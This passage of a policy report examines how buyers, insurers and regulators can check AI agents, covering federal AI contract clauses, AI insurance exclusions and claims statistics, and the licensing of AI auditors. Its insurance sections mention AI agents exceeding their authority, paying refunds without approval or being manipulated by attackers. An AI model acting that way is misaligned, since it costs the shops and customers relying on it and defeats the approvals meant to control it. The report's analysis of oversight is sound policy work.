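A contractor that lies in a self-assessment can lose the contract and be sued under the False Claims Act. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by not checking. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

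The defence contractor MORSECORP shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. In January 2021 it reported a security score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's case.

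Penalties deter only if the government catches enough offenders. The Small Business Administration estimates that full CMMC compliance can cost about $594,000. For a company that could save that much by lying but would pay $4.6 million if caught, lying would be profitable unless the chance of getting caught was above 13%. Most companies have other reasons to be honest, and those found to have committed fraud can also lose future contracts. Still, the calculation helps explain why the department wanted assessors to check compliance before it awarded a contract.

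The False Claims Act doesn't cover sales to private companies. A shop that relies on a vendor's false statement has to sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract, and its case will be much easier if the contract includes the statement.

### Contract terms to borrow from federal AI purchasing

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, issued a contract clause for AI in September 2026 and put it into effect on 19 October. The clause covers government purchases of chatbots, agents and similar systems built on large language models. Formal rulemaking is still to come. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, which matters because standard terms often let the vendor change the product at will.

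Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the structure of the clause. Some of its terms need strengthening for an agent that handles money:

| Term | GSA's clause | What the shop could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test | The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its users have it | The same, plus permission to attack the agent |
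| Notice of changes | Notice within seven days of identifying a material change that worsens results or weakens safeguards | Also 30 days' notice of any planned change of model, tool or permission |
| Time to try a new model | Reasonable efforts to provide access alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | The same, plus the right to leave if the new model fails the shop's tests |
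| Reporting problems | Notice within 72 hours of a material breach of the clause | Notice within 72 hours of any wrong payment above $500 or data leak, including at other customers with the same version |
| Records | A summary of the agent's recorded actions, available to software | The same, plus approval and payment logs that the shop can export |
| Suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time | The right to switch the agent off at once, with no fees while it is off for a safety fault |

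The seven-day deadline is weaker than it looks because it starts when the vendor identifies the change. If a change on 1 March makes the agent easier to fool and the vendor notices on 1 April, the vendor can wait until 8 April to give notice. By then the changed agent will have been paying refunds for 38 days. A vendor that rarely tests its agent may never notice the change. The shop therefore needs advance notice of planned changes, and it should keep its 300 complaints ready to run again.

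Vendors don't control everything they would have to promise, because another company may retire the model they use. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, giving them 61 days' notice. If Vendor B took 45 of those days to choose and install a replacement, the shop would have 16 left to test it, about half of GSA's window for a major version. When another company retires the model, GSA's clause requires the vendor only to give notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor. Zava suggests asking to see the developer's notice alongside the vendor's migration dates.

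The shop also needs a warranty, a promise that stated facts are true. Vendor B could reasonably warrant that the test report describes the version on sale, that the report includes every round of testing, and that AIUC has not suspended the certificate. No sensible vendor will warrant that its agent is safe, and a court might struggle to decide what that meant. The contract should require B to repeat its warranty at each update and state what B owes if it is false, such as a refund of fees, the cost of new tests and losses up to a fixed sum. A warranty is little help if the vendor can't pay, as PIP's patients found, so a buyer with a lot at stake may also want proof of insurance.

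Termination needs more care, because a certificate can lapse when a vendor fails a test or merely when an auditor is three weeks late. The contract could require B to report any lapse, suspension or narrowing of scope within five days. The shop could then immediately restrict the agent to drafting refunds, and could leave without penalty if B didn't restore the certificate within 60 days. A failed quarterly retest should have the same effect, since AIUC has no published procedure for handling one. GSA's June draft similarly required written notice and a chance to fix serious breaches before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

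Leaving a vendor also costs money. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's final clause caps what a contractor owes for decommissioning after such a termination at 25% of the order, or $50,000 on a $200,000 order. A private buyer is unlikely to get even that from a large vendor, but a small business may not need it if it pays monthly and can export its records.

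### Whether these demands favour large vendors

The cost of certification is largely fixed, so it burdens small vendors most. A $100,000 certificate adds $100 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers and $10,000 per customer for a vendor with ten. CSIS warns of the same effect in defence, where a company seeking its first contract may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it can compete. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a trade group, objected to GSA's first draft, arguing that unnecessary burdens can drive companies out of the government market and leave the government "less, not more, secure".

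Some of the cost pays for security that the buyer needs anyway. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, of which only $31,000 would go to the assessor. Much of the Small Business Administration's $594,000 was for security measures that contractors handling sensitive information should have had since 2017. If a small vendor charges less but can't afford to protect customer records, the shop will bear the cost of a leak.

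Dropping the demands could also hurt good small vendors. A buyer with no evidence about either agent will probably choose the name it recognises, so a start-up needs to show that its agent is better. Buyers can make that easier by accepting different kinds of evidence. A trial on the shop's own cases might take a start-up's engineer a day, and the shop would learn more from it than from many certificates.

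The timing of the requirement also affects the cost. If five vendors must each buy a $100,000 certificate before they can bid, they spend $500,000 and four get nothing for it. If only the winner has to get the certificate, before the agent starts handling money, the total is $100,000. The buyer could pay part of this in advance to help the winner fund it. Governments could also help. CSIS notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have programmes that can help companies pay for CMMC.

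Buyers can also ask for too much. CSIS reports that large defence contractors have demanded the stricter level of CMMC from small subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve sensitive information, partly because it might later. GSA moved in the other direction after industry objected to its drafts. Its final clause exempts tools that contractors use only internally and applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, but the government kept the right to run its own tests. A shop can likewise ask for outside adversarial tests only if the agent can move money or read customer records. For an agent that suggests gift ideas, an afternoon's trial is probably enough.

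## What insurers can require and what their prices reveal

An insurer sees the records of many companies and loses money when an agent it covers fails. It should therefore be better placed than one shop to learn whether a certificate means anything. It can use a standard in three ways:

- **As a condition of cover.** The policy pays only if the shop's refund agent holds a current certificate.
- **As a rating factor.** The certificate lowers the premium.
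- **As a source of loss data.** The insurer records every client's safeguards under the standard's headings, then checks which clients make claims.

To make certification a condition of cover, an insurer only has to judge that uncertified agents are too risky, but to set a fair discount it must estimate how much less certified agents cost in claims, and hardly anyone has the data for that yet. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has urged insurers to tie cover or premiums to independent assurance. Wahl (2026) supports the idea in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* but acknowledges that methods for measuring AI risk are still maturing. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance.

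### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered some AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". This default coverage began to change in January 2026, when Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The office is also known as ISO but is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001, so an "ISO AI form" from an insurance broker is likely to be an exclusion rather than a certificate.

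Insurers can choose whether to use the three forms. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them. CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if the harm arises out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury cover. CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage under a separate form for product liability.

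The forms define generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A refund agent built on a language model fits that definition. If the agent tells a customer that a smoking kettle is safe to use and the customer's kitchen burns, a shop with the CG 40 47 exclusion in its policy may have to pay for the damage out of its own funds. The exclusion doesn't affect mistaken refunds, because general liability insurance doesn't cover a shop's own lost money.

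*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over how far such exclusions reach. The insurer Berkley has a broader one, for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Read literally, it could apply when a fraudster used AI and the shop did not. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A useful question for a broker is how the policy determines whether AI caused a loss (Armilla, *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*).

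It is unclear how many insurers use the forms. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately. But in July a Verisk executive who helped write them told Jergler that he didn't know how many had. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 "exclusion records" in force in August, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many policies each record represents.

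### Policies written for AI agents

In November 2026 the cyber insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. Coverage starts on 1 January 2027. The policy covers an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, leaking data or being manipulated by an attacker. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it can pay for the investigation, money the business can't recover, runaway usage charges and claims from others.

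A $600 refund that the agent paid without approval could qualify. But the shop should write down what the agent may do, because otherwise it will struggle to show that the agent exceeded its authority.

*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell's underwriters look at how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them. These subjects overlap heavily with those in AIUC-1, but neither account of the launch mentions a certificate requirement. Neither gives the policy's limits, price or exclusions. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators haven't approved its price and wording, and that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

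Armilla has published more about its limits. Its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists coverage of up to $25 million in total per client and $5 million per model. Armilla covers companies that build or use AI, and its underwriters set the price after a technical review of each system. In one of its illustrative cases, the policy names an accuracy measure for a purchasing agent. When the agent falls below it and orders from the wrong suppliers, the policy covers the clients' claims. An insurer that uses such a measure has to find out how accurate the agent is, which a general certificate may not show.

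Testudo asks for less. According to Big "I", its policy involves no invasive audits, but it won't yet insure AI developers, vendors that sell AI as a service or companies that customise models. So the shop might get cover from Testudo when the agent's supplier could not. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor plans to monitor clients' agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

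### How many policies it takes to learn anything

Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, reports that Armilla's founder says the company can estimate, without years of claims data, how likely a model is to fail. An insurer can use such an estimate to set a first price, but only claims can show whether the estimate was right.

Suppose certified agents have a 1% chance of a claim each year and other agents a 2% chance. An insurer with 500 policies in each group would expect five claims from the certified agents and ten from the others. But in about one year in eight, the certified group would have at least as many claims as the other group, just by chance.

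To rely on the comparison, the insurer might want an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, which statisticians call 80% power. It might also accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when none exists. The number of policy-years needed in each group (one policy for one year is one policy-year) is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02:

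n = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

An insurer with 500 policies in each group would need more than four and a half years to collect enough data. By then AIUC would have revised AIUC-1 about 18 times, and few of the agents would still run on the same models. If certification reduced the claim rate only from 2% to 1.5%, the insurer would need about 10,800 policy-years in each group.

Insurers could learn faster by pooling their claims data. Woods and Moore write in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* that most cyber insurers are willing to share such data, but the few that see it as a competitive advantage tend to hold most of it. AI agents also make claims harder to investigate. Li, an actuarial consultant at the insurer Amerisure, attributes this to their thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour. A standard that required good logs would therefore help insurers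 investigate claims even if it prevented no incidents.

### When one model fails everywhere

The calculation assumes that claims are independent, but many agents run on the same few models. Lyons gives the example of a factory's AI inspection system that approves an entire defective production run, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

If an insurer has 1,000 policies, each covering one AI agent with a 1% chance of a claim per year, and the claims are independent, it will see about ten claims a year and very rarely more than 20. If all the agents use one model, and that model has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that makes every agent overpay, the average is still ten claims a year. But the insurer will see none in most years and 1,000 in a bad one. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so it could learn very little from a clean record. If each policy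 costs $1,000 a year and each claim costs $50,000, ten years of premiums would bring in $10 million and one bad year would cost $50 million.

Most real portfolios fall between these extremes. A standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of policies that share a model and ρ is the correlation between their claims. With 100 policies per model and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, which raises the required sample from 2,300 policy-years to about 13,700.

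Armilla's limit of $5 million per model gives it some protection, but 40 clients using the same model could still claim $200 million in total. An insurer therefore needs to know which model each agent uses and when it changes. Cyber insurers have been slow to respond to shared failures. Woods and Moore cite a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, in which 45% said events such as WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware attack, had no effect on their underwriting.

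### Do insurers make standards stricter?

The best precedents for optimism predate software. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance that included regular inspections by its own engineers. It paid when an insured boiler exploded, so it had good reason to find cracks before they caused an explosion. Underwriters Laboratories, the insurer-funded tester that AIUC's founders cite, dates from 1894.

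Both had an easier job than an AI insurer. An inspector could see or measure many of the faults, a boiler stayed much the same between visits, and one explosion didn't set off boilers in other factories. Even so, insurance alone didn't solve the problem. Massachusetts introduced legal rules for boilers in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its early record is discouraging. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and reviewed other studies. One study of 44 application forms found that insurers collected "only very rudimentary information" about technical systems, and that 45% of the pricing formulas filed with US regulators didn't account for information security. Policies rarely required basic precautions, and one underwriter said that accreditation to a standard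 didn't earn a "massive discount".

Competition helps explain this, because brokers steered clients towards the insurers with the least demanding applications, and an insurer that asked hard questions could lose business. Testudo's promise of no invasive audits may attract clients for the same reason. Discounts were also small compared with the cost of better security, and Woods and Moore suggest that they reward clients for security they already have rather than encouraging them to improve it. Insurers were more helpful after an attack, when they paid for lawyers and technical specialists who could limit the damage.

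Ransomware later changed the market. *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, by Woods, argues that it made room for insurers that could price risk accurately and push clients towards better security. By 2022 most insurers required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), according to Insurance Journal (2022). Insurers can become stricter, then, but in this case they did so after heavy losses. AI insurers may follow the same path, in which case stricter requirements would come too late for the buyers who suffer the first losses.

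### A false answer on the form

A requirement is only as good as the insurer's check that clients meet it. In April 2022, the insurer Travelers issued a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. Reed Smith (2022) puts the policy's value at $1 million. ICS had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access. Ransomware hit the company in May.

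Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used multifactor authentication (MFA) only for its firewall. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy. In August the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void from the start, so the court never decided whether ICS's statement about its MFA use was false.

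Travelers had a reason to check before issuing the policy, because ICS had told it about an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, in which hackers used an administrator's username and password. The insurer could find out after the loss whether the safeguard was in place, but that was too late to prevent the attack.

The agreement also ruled out payment to "any person or entity", so nobody with a claim against ICS could rely on the policy. A shop that asks its AI vendor for proof of insurance faces the same risk. If the vendor told its insurer that a person approves every refund above $500, and nobody does, the vendor could lose its cover when the shop needs it. The shop should ask to see what the vendor told the insurer and check that it matches what the vendor told the shop.

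### The claims record of Cyber Essentials

The most encouraging claims data come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that covers five basic areas of security, such as firewalls and software updates. The basic certificate is based on a self-assessment that an outside body reviews. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests.

Certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy, according to government figures in Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that the cybersecurity minister cited 92% when the government published the evaluation. Neither percentage comes with claim counts, so if the groups were the same size, an 80% reduction could mean 20 claims against 100 or one against five.

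Selection could also explain part of the gap. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate, and according to the evaluation, they may already have been more inclined towards security. Most thought they would highly likely have adopted the safeguards anyway. Certified organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get £25,000 of free cyber cover. If some claimed on that first, and the comparison left those claims out, their claims record would look better than it was.

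But selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. Suppose careful organisations have a 0.5% chance of a claim each year, careless ones have a 5% chance, and certification has no effect. If 95% of certified organisations and only 20% of the others were careful, their claim rates would be about 0.7% and 4.1%, so the certified group's rate would be 82% lower. A less extreme split would produce a smaller difference. The evaluation also cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's safeguards mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. The scheme therefore probably prevents some attacks, but 80% is too high an estimate of its effect.

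The government could get a better estimate by studying organisations that had little choice about getting certified. In the evaluation's survey, 35% of current and former certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. A before-and-after comparison of only these organisations would have much less selection bias. If governments begin to require certificates for AI agents, insurers could make the same comparison.

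### What a discount shows

Suppose a claim costs $100,000 on average. At the rates used earlier, an insurer would expect to pay $1,000 a year for a shop with a certified agent and $2,000 for a shop without one, so it could offer a $1,000 discount. That wouldn't persuade a supplier with one customer to buy a $100,000 certificate. But if 100 shops used the supplier's agent, their combined savings in a year would equal the cost of the certificate.

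If the insurer keeps the risk and earns nothing from the certificate, it offers a discount because it expects certified agents to lead to fewer or smaller claims. That expectation can be correct just because agents that were already safer are more likely to get certified, so the discount doesn't show that certification made any agent safer. It also provides no information about harms that the policy excludes.

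The discount is much weaker evidence if the insurer owns the standard. An insurer that earns $100,000 from each certificate could give ten shops $1,000 off each to help sell one certificate, and still profit even if the certificate had no effect on claims. The same caution applies to AIUC, which has a stake in both the certificates and the insurance.

Passing on the risk also weakens the evidence, because the company that sets the price may not pay the claims. Armilla's policies rely on capital from Lloyd's underwriters, and it names Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex as backers. Their willingness to take on the risk is better evidence than Armilla's own confidence, but a buyer would still need to know how much of it they pass to reinsurers.

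The shop can ask its broker for two quotes from an insurer with no stake in the certificate, one for an agent that has it and one for the same agent without it. If the prices are the same, the broker can ask whether the insurer thinks the certificate is worthless or has too little claims data to tell.

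## What regulators can require before recognising a standard

When a regulator misjudges a private standard, the losses fall on customers, job applicants and others who had no say, whereas an insurer that misjudges one loses money on policies it chose to sell. Regulators therefore have to decide how much weight to give a standard, and three different decisions are often called "recognition".

### Circulation, evidence and legal effect

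| Decision | What changes | Proof the regulator needs | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the standard circulate | Nothing. The owner can publish it and sell certificates | None in advance, but the owner's claims must be true | Buyers who trusted it |
| Accept it as evidence | Investigators and courts may give a certificate some weight | The full text, the assessor's report and signs that the scheme finds faults | People harmed in cases where the certificate misled someone |
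| Give it legal effect | Authorities must treat certified companies differently, for example by presuming that they comply | A complete file on the standard, and supervision of its assessors | Anyone harmed by a certified company, until recognition ends |

Mistakes do more harm at each step because they spread further and take longer to undo. Suppose 50 companies hold a certificate for agents that rank job applicants, and all 50 agents discriminate. If the certificate is only evidence, an investigator can examine the rankings and disregard the certificate, which might take 50 hours per company. If the law presumes that certified companies comply, the investigator must first build a case against that presumption, which might take 200 hours per company. The total rises from 2,500 hours to 10,000, so an agency with two investigators would need more than three years instead of less than one.

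Refusing to recognise a good standard is also a mistake, since suppliers then pay twice to prove the same thing. Accepting a new standard as evidence is a sensible default because the regulator can easily reverse that decision.

California reduced the legal weight of certification while it was writing SB 813, a law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that assess AI systems under government supervision. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an earlier version, a developer whose model had a certificate when someone was hurt would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the version that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, which is about as much weight as an audit method with no track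 record deserves.

### What the owner should submit

Regulators should expect plenty of confident applicants. When the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed assurance specialists, people from several organisations each suggested that their own was best placed to lead on standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*. An owner that wants legal effect for its standard should submit seven things:

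1. **The full text, free for anyone to inspect.** Rejected job applicants need to read the rules as much as buyers do. The owner may have to keep some test cases secret so that suppliers can't train their agents on them, but it can publish the scoring rules and show the cases to the regulator.
2. **The record of objections.** This should include the owner's replies and any objection that it rejected. The regulator can then ask the objectors whether the replies answered them.
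3. **A clause-by-clause legal match.** As well as the evidence for each duty, the table should list the duties that the standard leaves out.
4. **Pilot results, including refusals.** The owner should report refusals and withdrawals, and how well its assessors find known faults.
5. **Rules on conflicts of interest.** The owner should disclose what it earns from certificates, advice and insurance, and who can overrule its commercial staff.
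6. **A complaints process.** It should be open to anyone whom a certified agent has affected, and the owner should publish the outcomes.
7. **A plan for withdrawal.** The plan should say what happens to existing certificates if the regulator ends recognition or the owner goes out of business.

The pilot can measure how often assessors pass unsound agents, which ordinary certification cannot, because a regulator can plant faults in some of the agents. The regulator might remove the approval check from one refund agent and connect another to the wrong customer database, then mix 20 such faulty agents with 20 sound ones. If the assessors catch 18 of the 20 faulty agents, their measured detection rate is 90%. With so few agents, the true rate could be as low as 72%, because assessors with that rate would catch at least 18 about one time in twenty. The regulator needs the sound agents to measure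 how often assessors fail agents wrongly, because an assessor who failed every agent would catch every fault.

A regulator without a plan for withdrawing recognition will hesitate to act when a standard proves faulty. If 1,000 suppliers depend on the standard, ending recognition overnight could put all of them in breach of the law. A better plan would stop new certificates at once and give existing holders, say, six months to find other evidence, unless the fault is dangerous enough to justify switching agents off.

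Recognition should also apply to a named edition. A regulator can't fully review AIUC-1 every quarter, but it could let the owner add tests freely and require approval to remove or weaken one.

### Powers over assessors

A good standard is of little use if its assessors skip the work. A regulator that licenses assessors can revoke the licences of those who do. Licences should depend on competence and independence, and the regulator needs the power to suspend them quickly.

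Under central assignment, the regulator or a fund it controls chooses the assessor and pays a fixed fee. This addresses the problem that assessors want clients to rehire them. Random assignment was one of the reforms that together made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest. AI assessors' skills vary more than pollution auditors' do, so a regulator might choose at random from the three or four firms qualified to test a given kind of agent.

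Repeat audits make careless work risky for assessors. An assessor that skips a week of adversarial testing might save $30,000. If the regulator repeats one audit in ten and would notice the skipped work in four out of five repeats, the assessor has an 8% chance of being caught. The penalty must then exceed $375,000 to make skipping unprofitable. If the regulator repeats one audit in five, the penalty need only exceed $187,500. Losing a licence can be a sufficient penalty without a fine if the licence would have earned the assessor more than the required penalty.

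Europe made unannounced inspections compulsory for medical devices after the PIP scandal, and they would be much cheaper for software. An assessor could pose as a customer on the shop's website and ask for a $600 refund. It could also pick a date one morning and ask for the agent's complete log for that date by noon, leaving the supplier little time to alter it.

Buyers can use published reports to compare assessors as well as suppliers. A regulator could publish each assessor's refusal rate next to the faults that repeat audits found in its work.

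Liability is the hardest of these powers to set. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, reports that who is liable when an approved system causes harm is almost entirely unresolved. It argues that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field. This argument has some force because a firm with $5 million in assets can't pay for a $1 billion disaster, however negligent it was. But a firm that no victim can sue has less reason to be careful. Liability for reckless work, capped at several times the fee and backed by compulsory insurance, would avoid both extremes.

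### US oversight of company auditors

American company auditing is the most developed model for several of these powers. Until 2002, accounting firms mostly reviewed each other's work. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits a company listed in the US must register with the Board. The Board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It picks audits, examines the working papers and publishes part of its findings. It can also fine a firm or revoke its registration. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for most of the Board's work, so its income doesn't depend on audit firms choosing it.

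The Act also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Independent directors, rather than the executives whose figures are being checked, hire the auditor, and the lead partner must change after five years. AIUC's practice of helping suppliers close gaps and then testing the result would fit badly with rules like these.

The best evidence that inspections work comes from abroad. Some countries, including China, long refused to admit the Board's inspectors. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the Board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Lamoreaux found no such difference before the inspections began, which makes it less likely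 that these auditors were already better. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to surprises in companies' earnings after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

The Board's own statistics are harder to interpret. In 2023 its inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in about 46% of the audits they examined. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports further improvement in 2025. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so these percentages don't describe audits in general. The rate could also have fallen because inspections became gentler. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the Board's chair announced plans in June to change the inspection programme, which may make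 future figures hard to compare with past ones. In August the Board also said it would close its investor advocate's office, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect, partly by hiring Board employees, and reworked some of those audits in advance. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. An AI regulator that repeats a sample of audits must keep the sample secret, and should restrict how soon its staff can join the firms they inspect.

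### The proposals in late 2026

Most of the American proposals are based on regulatory markets, an idea developed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In such a market, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find better ways of achieving the outcomes.

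SB 813 sets up a way for auditors to be recognised as IVOs, but it doesn't require any company to hire one. California's Government Operations Agency must set out by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify and how it can lose that status. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the metrics and methods they propose to use. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

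From 1 January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will allow only auditors on a public register to sell or conduct "covered" AI audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines controls needed for compliance with state law. If the register uses the same definition, a purely commercial AIUC-1 audit may not be covered.

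Legislators also weakened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start work at the client the week after the audit ends.

The state estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If fees from 50 auditors had to cover that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would exclude many small firms.

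Illinois has created demand for independent AI auditors through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls it the first US state AI law to make companies hire such auditors. The Act covers large developers of frontier models and concerns catastrophic risks. Legislators in California and New York had removed similar requirements from their bills in 2025, according to the memo *AI Audits*. Chicago Tribune's *Column* (2026) objects that the Illinois law relies on a profession that doesn't exist. That is a fair warning about timing, but the profession may not develop until companies have to hire auditors.

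In Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go furthest. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold bad findings. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report this.

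The bill would take away an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. The IVO could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, though perhaps also to pad their reports with trivial ones. The bill's liability rules are much weaker. Victims could sue an IVO over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The owners of a destroyed factory couldn't sue it for their losses, even if it had knowingly approved a dangerous model.

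| Power | Company auditors under the PCAOB | California's two laws | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence that the state can remove | Yes | Yes, by designation and registration | Yes |
| Central assignment | No. Independent directors choose | No. The client chooses | No. The developer chooses |
| Repeat checks | Regular inspections of selected audits | The state may investigate alleged violations | The government may order a new assessment to validate findings |
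| Published results | Part of each inspection report | Summaries of each IVO's methods go to the legislature | A redacted copy of each assessment |
| Lawsuits by victims | Possible under securities law | Left to existing law | Almost none |

Other proposals are less advanced. Virginia's HB 797 originally provided for state licences (LegiList, *HB 797*, 2026), but the enacted version ordered a feasibility study, due on 1 November, according to the policy tracker PRIA. The Transparency Coalition, which worked on several of these laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (7 December 2026)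 reports on the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend California's AI rules to more companies.

The UK has chosen to build up the assurance profession before requiring anyone to use it. In its roadmap, it considers credentials for individual assessors, certification of assessment methods and accreditation of firms. The blog post *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, by wildandempty, summarises the practical steps: a consortium to work on ethics codes, skills and access to information, and an £11 million fund for new testing methods, with a first call planned for spring 2026. The roadmap does not require audits or provide for certification of AI products.

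Better training would help, but many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they held technical qualifications. The UK plan does little about who chooses and pays the assessor. However, a government that required audits today would be making people buy tests of uncertain value. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes effective assessment of AI systems as an unsolved technical and policy problem.

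### Private verifiers or a public inspector

Supporters of private verifiers argue mainly that nobody yet knows how to test AI systems well. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says the government can't just run the tests itself because "the tests don't exist yet". Several firms trying different methods may find good ones faster than a single agency would, and they can pay salaries that attract people from AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that each verifier would want to protect its track record and could lose its licence.

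Developers would choose among these verifiers, and the Foundation predicts that they will avoid any with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a verifier may be slow and expensive because it is thorough, so developers may avoid thorough verifiers too. A bad verifier can also keep its good reputation until after the harm is done. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed only after Enron's investors had lost their money.

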